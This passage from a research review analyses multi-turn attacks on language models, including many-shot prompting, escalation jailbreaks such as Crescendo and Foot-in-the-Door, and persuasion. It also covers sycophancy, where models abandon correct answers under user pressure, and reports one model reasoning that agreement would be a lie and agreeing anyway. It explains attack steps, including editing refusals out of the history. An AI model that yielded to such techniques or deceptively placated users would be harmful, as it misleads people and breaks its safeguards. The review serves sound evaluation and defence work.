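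The same bad advice had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as excerpts from documents, with misaligned answer rates of 0.6% for finance and 0.8% for sports. Adding an explicit request to continue in the same style raised the rate for financial documents from 0% to 68%. The same request attached to sound advice produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore required both the bad content and a cue to treat it as behaviour to continue. A dialogue that ends where the assistant's next reply should go provides such a cue. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, some of this is ordinary instruction-following, since a model that follows a request to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

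The effect was weaker with more examples, the opposite of the power law. With two to eight financial examples, about 40% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but with 64 examples only 8% were, and refusals became more common. The sweep used only one set of examples, so the decline could come from which examples the researchers added rather than how many.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. After the financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each of those results is based on only 32 answers, and a model with a true rate of 5% would give none in 32 about one time in five. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

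Liu and colleagues tested a simple precaution on Gemini. Prompts that explicitly asked the model to continue the bad pattern had produced misaligned answers in 40% to 56% of cases. When the researchers added a system message (the developer's instructions, which rank above the user's) saying that the material was untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 out of 105 in all four tests. They didn't try attacks designed to get around the message. The result gives developers who assemble prompts from retrieved documents and old conversations a reason to label that material clearly.

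### Tests on models from 2026

Few studies have run the plain many-shot attack on recent models. He and Li (2026) used it as a baseline for another method in *For Research Purpose Only*. Prompts with 256 examples had a success rate of 0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because filters on the company's developer interface blocked them. The filters protected the product, but the result doesn't show how the model would have answered if the prompts had reached it. The closest evidence is a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which twelve harmful examples raised the attack's success rate to about 50% on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Researchers can fit the original power law to a model only if its provider reveals token probabilities, which is why the 2024 study left out Google's models.

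Safety filters can also fail on long prompts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens. When harmless text surrounded the unsafe passage, the share of unsafe inputs they caught fell from 76% to 25% as inputs grew longer. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the same space, they still caught about 67% at the longest length. A standard many-shot prompt consists almost entirely of harmful exchanges, so it resembles the repeated passage and is comparatively easy to catch. The harmless filler that Kim and colleagues used would be closer to the surrounding harmless text, which made unsafe passages harder to catch.

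## Experiments with conversations that escalate step by step

In an escalation attack, the attacker starts with harmless requests and approaches the forbidden one in steps. The model writes its own replies, whereas in a many-shot attack the attacker writes both sides of an invented conversation. Anyone who can open a chat window can try an escalation attack. If it succeeds, the cause might be the gradual approach, the extra tries or the longer context.

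### How the attacks work

The survey by Li and colleagues describes these attacks as a loop. The attacker, which in most experiments is a second language model, writes a message based on its goal and on the history, meaning all the messages and replies so far. The target model replies, and the software adds both texts to the history. A judge then scores the reply. If *s*ₜ is the score at turn *t*, the attack succeeds when

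*s*ₜ ≥ *τ* for some *t* ≤ *N*

where *τ* is the score that counts as a success and *N* is the maximum number of turns. One good turn is enough, so a longer attack gives the judge more chances to find a success and also more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time. It would then report a success in 40% of ten-turn conversations in which the model did nothing wrong.

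In many attacks, the judge's score also guides the attacker, who continues if the score is high and rephrases, backtracks or starts again if it is low.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced an attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a general question about the subject. Each later message refers to something in the model's previous reply and asks for a little more, so the attacker seldom has to state the goal. If the model refuses, the attacker goes back, edits the message and continues from there, which also removes the refusal from the history. Each message may look harmless on its own, so detecting the attack depends on how much of the conversation the monitor sees.

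Foot-in-the-Door, which Weng, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, is named after a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker sends a series of requests, each somewhat more explicit than the last. When the model refuses one, the attacker adds an intermediate request between it and the last one the model answered.

Early experiments reported very high success rates. Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on seven chat systems and open models, with ten forbidden tasks each and up to four attempts per task. They reported success in 69 of the 70 combinations, although in two of them a separate filter reacted to the output. In the same year, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70%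 of the time against defences that automated single-message attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. These results showed that single-message tests can badly overstate a model's safety. The reported rates are a poor guide to current ones, because companies have since replaced most of the models.

### Search budgets and judges

Early papers also gave their attacks different numbers of tries and used different judges. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five escalation attacks from interchangeable parts and tested them on the same 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They first gave each attack its original settings, its own judge and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different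 judges agreed. The table shows attack success rates on GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original settings, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
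| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rises from fourth place in the first column to first place in the last column, while Foot-in-the-Door falls from third place to last place. The smaller budget hurt ActorBreaker most, because it normally abandons failed approaches and starts new ones. The stricter judging hurt Foot-in-the-Door most. On GPT-5, Crescendo had the lowest rate of the five methods under the original settings (24.1%) but the second highest under the strict settings (18.3%), behind X-Teaming (25.2%).

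The strict figures may be somewhat too low. Because all three judges must agree, one overly cautious judge can rule out a real success. An attack also stops as soon as its own judge scores it a success, so a lenient judge may end a conversation before the model gives an answer that the other two would also count. Even so, the fall from 86.8% to 17.6% means that most of Foot-in-the-Door's reported successes on GPT-4o depended on which judge was used.

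Comparing success rates across papers is even riskier. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 17.5% for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o, while *MT-JailBench* reports 92.5% for the same attack and model under the original settings. Both figures are for HarmBench requests.

*MT-JailBench* swapped parts of Crescendo for parts of other attacks and found that replacing the component that writes the messages lowered success the most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after reading the model's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. This fits the idea that using the replies matters, though the attacks' message writers also differ in other ways.

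### Repeating a request or working up to it

If escalation worked only by giving the attacker more tries or making the context longer, asking the same forbidden question ten times should work about as well. Li and colleagues tested this in their survey with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. In one condition, the attacker asked directly. In the second, it repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third, it used Foot-in-the-Door with a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

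| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated after refusal | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalated | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added 2 to 6 percentage points, and escalation added 39 to 62. If each request had a 12% chance of success on GPT-4o and every try were independent, at least one of ten tries would have succeeded 72% of the time, but the observed rate was 18%. One reason is that requests differ, and the model may answer 12 of the 100 fairly reliably and almost never answer the rest, so retrying gains little. Another is that the tries were not independent, because each refusal stayed in the context and counted as evidence for refusing again.

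If the second possibility is correct, repetition is a flawed control, because it fills the conversation with refusals as it lengthens it. The survey did not test ten tries in ten new conversations, which would have measured the value of extra tries without the effect of earlier refusals. Foot-in-the-Door is also the attack whose successes were most sensitive to the choice of judge in *MT-JailBench*. The survey used the same judge for all three approaches, so the comparison is fairer than one between papers. But an escalating conversation contains many replies to milder versions of the request, which gives a lenient judge more chances to count one of them as a success.

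A second experiment in the survey comes closer to separating the effect of escalation from that of conversation length. The attacker asked a series of preparatory questions and then one of 50 forbidden ones. The number of turns stayed the same, but the preparatory questions either became steadily more harmful, stayed mild or came in mixed order.

| Preparatory questions | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
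|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly harmful | 96% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Mild throughout | 96% | 100% | 90% | 66% | 96% | 46% | 48% |
| Mixed order | 24% | 28% | 100% | 60% | 94% | 48% | 66% |

In this design, a run of mild questions without any escalation raised the rates to 96% for Qwen2, 46% for Llama-3 and 48% for Gemma-2-9B. Subtracting the gains the survey reports gives starting rates of about 0% for Qwen2 and Llama-3 and 2% for Gemma-2-9B. Repeating the refused request had the opposite result. The difference makes sense if the effect depends on the model's own replies, since it answers mild questions and refuses forbidden ones.

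In the table, rising harm clearly outperformed mild questions on Llama-3 (by 36 points) and Gemma-2-9B (by 24 points). On ChatGLM its lead over mild questions was 8 points, or four requests out of 50. It tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with mixed order on Mistral. These results only partly support the survey's claim that rising harm gave the strongest results on every model, with the largest gaps on well-defended ones such as ChatGLM and Llama-3.

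Small gaps in the table deserve little weight, because a follow-up on the same models got different results with a similar, evenly paced escalation. It reached 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama-3, compared with 74% and 82% in the table. The mixed-order results for the Vicuna models are also odd. Vicuna-7b complied 98% of the time after the first step in the follow-up, so it is hard to see why its rate was only 24% when the questions were shuffled.

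The follow-up compared seven ways of pacing the escalation between a fixed start and end. The average final success rate ranged from 71% to 90%, and the best pace differed between models. More pressure did not always raise the success rate. Under one schedule, the rate on Llama-3 fell from 44% to 20% at the last step.

### Replaying finished attacks

The survey suggests that earlier turns matter. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) examined the same question by removing the beginnings of successful attacks. They kept the attacker's last few messages word for word and sent them in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. For each attack, they recorded the smallest number of final messages that reached the original score and divided it by the total number of messages. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every message.

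They tested two automated attacks, one against Llama-3.3-70B and the other against Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 harmful requests and at most five turns. Attacks that succeeded in two turns had average ratios of 0.73 and 0.68. A two-message attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. Longer attacks had an average ratio between 0.5 and 0.6. A larger run with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages.

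This measure is biased towards short histories. The procedure looks for the shortest version that works, and models answer somewhat randomly, so a short version that usually fails still counts if it succeeds when the researchers try it. Suppose each version of a five-message attack had a one-in-five chance of working, whatever its length, and the researchers tried each version once. Among attacks with at least one working version, the average ratio would also be 0.51. Attacks with no working version have no ratio, so their number affects how to interpret the average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

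In their 2025 paper *M2S* (multi-turn to single-turn), Ha, Kim and colleagues rewrote human attackers' conversations as single structured prompts. These prompts often worked as well as the original conversations, and in the best case 17.5 percentage points better. A real exchange with the model is therefore not always necessary once somebody has written the messages. But such a prompt can carry information from the entire conversation, so its success does not show that the early messages were useless. Wei and colleagues ran a stricter test by removing the early messages altogether.

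### Finding the messages and using them

These findings are easier to reconcile if escalation both helps the attacker find messages that work and creates a context in which the model is more likely to comply. A replay measures only the second effect, because the attacker has already found the messages. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the removed turns may have been needed to find the later ones.

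The survey has some direct evidence that the search helps. It tested three versions of X-Teaming, each with seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed one fixed plan, the second chose among several plans according to their scores, and in the third, a language model read the whole conversation before deciding what to do next.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini-3.1-Flash |
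|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 77% | 54% | 47% | 27% |
| Chooses among plans by score | 81% | 64% | 60% | 34% |
| Reads the conversation and adapts | 98% | 82% | 70% | 47% |

The adaptive version did 20 to 28 points better than the fixed plan with the same number of turns. Learning from the replies appears to make each turn more effective, although the fixed version also had only one plan to draw on, which may account for some of the difference. The fixed plan still succeeded fairly often, so adapting to the replies can't fully explain why these attacks work.

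The best evidence for the second effect comes from experiments that change the history and keep the final question the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this as part of a framework called STAR, which gives the model a professional role to address, softens the wording of the request and then builds up a conversation. Shuffling the earlier turns or cutting them short substantially reduced compliance. Inserting a refusal anywhere in the history also reduced compliance, most of all when the refusal came near the end or replaced the first turn. This supports the idea that refusals left in the context protect the model, and may help explain why repeating a refused request achieves so little.

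The STAR experiments also limit how much success can be attributed to accumulated history. On JailbreakBench requests, the full method succeeded against Llama-3-8B 94% of the time. Removing the history lowered success by 25.5 percentage points, more than removing any other component, but the method still succeeded about 68% of the time when the model read each message without any earlier turns. The softened wording, the role and the retries seem to account for most of the success in this case.

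Measurements inside the model are consistent with this. Earlier research had found a direction in models' internal activations along which larger values go with a stronger tendency to refuse. In Llama-3-8B, this value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of the STAR conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third, so about 94% of the fall came in the first turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift is abrupt and that an attack need not gradually weaken the model's tendency to refuse. However, they measured this in one small model, with a method designed to change the framing at the start. The value might fall differently in a Crescendo conversation, which begins with an ordinary question.

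Two effects together explain most of the results: earlier exchanges influence the model, and extra turns let the attacker search for messages that work. Answered questions on a related subject make further answers more likely, while refusals make them less likely. A few answered questions, or one well-framed message, may be enough, which is why replays can drop the early turns. The attacker often needs more turns than that to find the right messages. The apparent size of each effect depends on the number of tries and the judge. No single study has used the same requests and judges to compare the full conversation, its last message alone, the same messages in a different order, and an equal number of fresh tries. That comparison would show how much each effect contributes.

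### Does mere exposure lower a model's guard?

Some researchers explain these attacks with theories from human psychology. The mere exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more after seeing it repeatedly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MEEA*, propose that repeated exposure to mild material on a sensitive subject similarly weakens a model's safeguards. Their attack builds a chain of related low-risk messages, then uses an automated search to improve them based on how harmful the model's replies are and how close they come to the attack's goal.

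They tested 100 harmful requests on five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The attack success rate averaged 92.6%, compared with 79.6% for their own run of Foot-in-the-Door. GPT-4o was the main judge. The paper's text gives an average of 91.5% for the two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but the rates in its table average 89.6%.

The researchers also removed parts of the attack one at a time.

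| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| No automated search | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| No feedback on harm and closeness to the goal | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Final message only | 51.5% | 53.3% |

The earlier messages clearly helped, since success nearly doubled when they were present. But the final message alone still succeeded about half the time, much as the last message was often enough in the replays of two-turn attacks. Searching for good messages added roughly 20 points, and this gain is again separate from the effect of the conversation.

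These experiments don't isolate the effect of mere exposure. In the *MEEA* conversations, the messages moved steadily closer to the forbidden goal, so exposure and escalation increased together. A test of the theory would repeat mild messages without escalating and compare them with equally long conversations on an unrelated subject. The survey's condition with only mild questions comes closer to such a test. Repetition helped the attack there, although less than escalation did on the better-defended models. That result doesn't require anything like human familiarity, because a model that continues the pattern of a conversation in which the assistant has answered every question would behave the same way.

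Zhang, Liu and colleagues also observed that highly toxic messages tended to provoke stronger refusals and reverse some of the earlier shift. This agrees with the STAR tests in which an inserted refusal reduced later compliance. A step that is too large can therefore set an attacker back by more than one turn.

### Commitment and other forms of persuasion

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested persuasion more directly, together with Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on the subject. One principle they used was commitment, in which a person who has agreed to something small feels bound to stay consistent. Foot-in-the-Door relies on the same principle. Other principles included authority, which invokes an expert, and unity, which appeals to a shared identity.

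*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, found that persuasion raised compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance with requests about making regulated drugs rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

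The rise of 16 points is less than half the 39-point rise in the earlier study. Better safety training or the extra reasoning may explain the difference, but the follow-up also changed the models and expanded the experiment, so the two figures do not establish a trend. The follow-up models complied with about a third of the requests without persuasion, so reporting only the 51.3% compliance rate with persuasion would have made the techniques look three times as effective as they were.

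The pooled result covers several techniques, so it does not show how much commitment contributes. It also does not show that models respond to persuasion for the same reasons people do. The researchers call the behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour but may not have the same inner causes. Models are trained on many conversations in which people defer to experts or stay consistent with what they said before, and may reproduce that pattern. The study is useful to someone testing a model because of its scale and its comparison with unpersuasive requests, which most escalation experiments lack.

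### Success rates on models from 2026

The replay study also provides some of the few figures for recent models tested under the same conditions. Wei and colleagues first ran the unmodified X-Teaming and ActorBreaker attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to five turns each. The attacker was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the highest of five possible scores counted as a success. The first four models in the table date from 2026, and the last two are older.

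| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |

The newer models did better, but they differ widely. X-Teaming succeeded more than three times as often on Gemini 3.8 Flash as on GPT-5.6 Luna. With 159 requests, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 8 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse-Glimmer-30B under X-Teaming could easily be due to chance. The table has no column for direct requests, so it can't show how much of each rate the escalation caused.

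Five turns is a low limit, and a real attacker faces none unless the provider imposes one. When Wei and colleagues let the failed X-Teaming attacks continue for up to five more turns, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The attacking model may matter as well. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) describes experiments in which models that reason at length attacked other models in conversation. When the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a control that does not reason in this way, only 4 of 900 replies received the highest harm score. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was also the attacker in the survey, where Foot-in-the-Door reached 71% on GPT-4o. The two experiments used different targets and judges, but the contrast suggests that a detailed attack procedure can partly make up for a weaker attacker.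 Since Qwen2.5-32B is much older than the 2026 models it was attacking, a more capable attacker following the same procedure could produce higher rates than those in the table.

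## Experiments that push a model off a correct answer

An attacker can seek a false answer without asking for anything forbidden, so the model has no reason to refuse. Experiments on this kind of steering start with a question the model answers correctly. The experimenter then objects, argues for a wrong answer or adds misleading details, and asks again. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. The Wharton experiments used similar pressure to get help with forbidden requests.

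### Three early experiments

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a question, receives a scripted challenge and then confirms or changes its answer. The experiment covered 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven sets of questions and five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 changed 13% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 62%. Models changed 27% of their answers when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and 57% when "I don't think so" was added in front of it.

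Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but accuracy still fell because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 was right 88.4% of the time at first, and it changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. At those rates, over 1,000 questions it would change about 92 right answers and about 35 wrong ones, and the wrong ones would not always change to the right option.

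In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to change models' answers with arguments instead of a bare challenge. GPT-4 wrote false messages that appealed to logic, credibility or emotion, and the experimenters sent them over up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the original multiple-choice question again and left that exchange out of the conversation history. By the end, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions it had answered correctly at first, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%. Appeals to logic worked best in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

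Each conversation stopped at the first wrong answer, so these rates could not fall from turn to turn. A model that gave a wrong answer at random on 3% of the checks would appear to have been misled on 11% of questions after four turns.

In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as an attacker to rewrite medical exam questions, adding patient details that play on stereotypes but should not change the right answer. If the tested model still answered correctly, the attacker used its reasoning to try again. Each attempt began in a fresh context, so no pressure built up on the tested model, and the method measures the attacker's search for a misleading version. According to Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* article, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 74.4% after one attack and 62.2% after four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 87.3% to 66.2% after four, and GPT-3.5's from 64.2% to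 33.0%.

Some of that fall could come from asking repeatedly. If a model had a 5% chance of getting each question wrong every time it was asked again, its accuracy would drop from 87.4% to about 71% after four more tries, even without misleading details. Ness and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the effect in a few cases that doctors had picked out, by writing 30 harmless versions of each rewrite with the same sentence structure. The misleading version clearly stood out from the harmless ones in only one case. For the others, the probability of an effect at least as large by chance ranged from 0.1 to 0.63.

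That case also shows how hard it is to write purely misleading details. The correct diagnosis was sickle cell disease, and the added details included a sibling with a related inherited disorder and parents from a region where a rival diagnosis is common. The laboratory results still pointed to sickle cell disease, but the added details could reasonably have made a doctor a little less sure.

### Subtracting the random changes

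A control group can measure how many answers would change without an objection. Suppose the quiz assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right. It then changes 20 of those 80 answers (25%) when a user objects, and 8 (10%) when the user only repeats the question, so the pressure accounts for 15 percentage points. With only 80 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points if the two runs are independent.

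A high flip rate can occur with little steering, because an attacker who wants the model to answer C gains only when it changes its answer to C. If 9 of the 20 changes under pressure were to C, and 3 of the 8 changes in the control were, the gain over the control is 6 answers in 80, or 7.5 percentage points.

Repeating the question is an imperfect control because it may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a more closely matched control. They replayed each conversation in two versions that both included the model's first answer and the request to answer again, and removed only the user's objection from one. The control mattered because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems without any objection.

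The table shows, in percentage points, how much two kinds of objection raised the rate of changed answers above the control. The questions were 240 short moral cases, so a change isn't necessarily an error.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

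Across ten models, how easily a stated opinion moved a model was almost uncorrelated with how easily a dispute did (the average correlation was −0.01), so a single sycophancy score can't rank models for both. Averages also hide the most vulnerable questions, which an attacker who can choose the question would pick. On the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5's own repeated answers were most divided, the stated opinion added 91.7 points.

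Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that differences in wording had distorted results from the SycEval benchmark. Objections made before the model answered had seemed more effective than those made afterwards, but among the mildest objections, only the early ones named an answer for the model to adopt. Adding a named answer to the later objections raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points in five tests on small open models. In three of those tests, the later objections then worked better than the early ones. Part of the rise occurs because a model that drops its answer without a suggestion may choose any of the others, but an attacker who wants a particular answer still has good reason to name it.

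Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question, whereas the FlipFlop experiment used only the most likely reply. If a model abandons its correct answer in 20% of replies, its most likely reply still keeps that answer, so the FlipFlop method would record no effect.

### Sustained pressure on current models

The early experiments lasted a few turns, but the conversations in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran for up to 25. A second model played a user convinced of something false, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and wrote each new argument in response to the tested model's last reply. A judge ended the conversation once the tested model stated the falsehood as a general truth. In other conversations, the user held a stereotype about a group of people. The table shows the share of 100 conversations in which the model gave in.

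| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to state the correct position in its first reply. Tang and colleagues suggest that the stereotype rates are lower because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a fact against a persistent user.

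The experiment had no control conversations without pressure, and a judge's false alarms add up over many turns, as they do in escalation attacks. A false-alarm rate of 2% per reply would end 38% of conversations within 24 turns. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the tested models, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the false-fact replies in a sample. Errors on that scale could explain part of the later rise, but hardly Gemini 3.1 Pro's 93% by turn 10.

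Adapting to the model's replies seems to make pushback more effective, as it does in escalation attacks. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, fixed scripts succeeded within five turns 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the adaptive user. Emotional appeals may also help. Across both sets of conversations and six models, including two small open models not shown in the table, the tested model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal and 22% of turns with plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals more when the model's position was already weakening.

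Several rounds of pressure don't always produce more wrong answers than one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models and reports higher rates of sycophancy after several rounds than after one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) covers five models that handle images as well as text. Its most effective kind of pressure produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time in a single turn and 51.7% over several.

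*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. A user tried to talk each model out of facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 or the Earth's being round. Many of the older models gave way to appeals to friendship and trust. Some of the newer ones resisted these appeals but yielded to general arguments that a model trained on text can't really know anything. Every model gave way to at least one approach, though the standard was easy to meet, since one success in five runs was enough and merely suspending judgement counted as giving way.

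### Drift without an argument

A model's answers can also shift when nobody is arguing with it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a task. Some models spent ten rounds debating another model or reading its attempts to persuade them. Others read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online.

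| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

These figures are the shares of positions that changed. The first two columns can't be compared directly with the last two. The debates used moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and another refused, which are borderline questions on which answers change easily, while the reading and research tests used 51 political survey questions. Geng and colleagues report no control in which a model read the same amount of unrelated text. However, GPT-5's 1.7% after research suggests that its political answers seldom changed at random, so most of its 13.5% after reading is probably a real effect. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the debates, because they used different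 questions.

The effect of reading length varied between works. With two conservative works, more reading generally led to more changed positions, while with two progressive ones, any change usually came early. A long document could therefore bias an assistant's later answers even if it contains no instructions or questions, and a user who asked for a summary would have no reason to suspect this.

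### Changed belief or compliance?

A model that switches to a false answer may now rate that answer as more likely to be true, or it may only be saying what the user seems to want. In about a quarter to a half of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the question set, the model went along with the falsehood at some point but still gave the right answer when Xu and colleagues asked the original question in their unrecorded checks. Counting agreeable replies would therefore have overstated how many answers changed. But the user's arguments were still in the context during these checks, so a wrong answer there could also be compliance.

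Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, describe confirming a change of belief by asking the original question again without the persuasion. If the question is asked in a fresh conversation and nothing carries over from the first, the model should answer as it did at the start, apart from random variation. This can show that the shift was confined to the context, but not whether the model was persuaded while the arguments were there.

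Models that write out their reasoning before replying give more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues found the correct position still present in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. This looks like compliance, but written reasoning is an imperfect record. When MedFuzz changed an answer, 10% to 20% of the GPT models' explanations mentioned none of the added details.

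Another indirect test is whether a model's actions change. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed 40.6% of the time, somewhat less often than its stated positions. Over longer conversations, stated positions levelled off early while actions kept shifting. Because the shifts reached the models' actions, they were more than polite agreement, whatever their inner cause.

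If the model can still produce the right answer, a developer could defend against this pressure by asking a second copy the same question without the user's objections and comparing the answers. But the second copy would also miss any objection that was correct.

### When a model ought to change its answer

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an objection should move a model. Suppose the quiz assistant gives B odds of 4 to 1 over C, and a user who picks correctly between the two 70% of the time says C. The objection multiplies the odds of C by 7/3, so B is still favored by about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The assistant should be less sure but keep its answer. A new argument could justify switching to C, but merely repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, so a switch on the fifth repetition is hard to defend.

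*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that nobody knows these probabilities in real conversations, so the rule serves as an ideal to measure against. *BASIL* (2025) applies the rule to models and finds that pressure increased the error of those that already reacted too strongly to evidence. Pressure usually moved models that reacted too weakly closer to the correct probability, but by accident. On a benchmark that scores only final answers, this could look like better reasoning.

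Training can reduce flipping. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on invented conversations in which the assistant kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones. The best version reduced the average loss of accuracy after a challenge from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they kept out of the training, the loss fell from 26.5 points to 12.9. They note that a model trained never to change its answer would score perfectly on this measure but would not correct its mistakes when challenged.

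*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that reducing sycophancy also made models generally less responsive to their context. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true corrections and 25% of false ones, and training halves both rates. The trained model ends up with the right answer more often only if fewer than about 22% of the objections it receives are true. An attacker's objections are all false, but ordinary users' objections may well be true more than 22% of the time. A defence that performs very well against attackers could therefore make the model less accurate for ordinary users. To measure both effects, a test has to include true corrections and report their results separately from those for false ones.

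## Experiments with agent memory and user feedback

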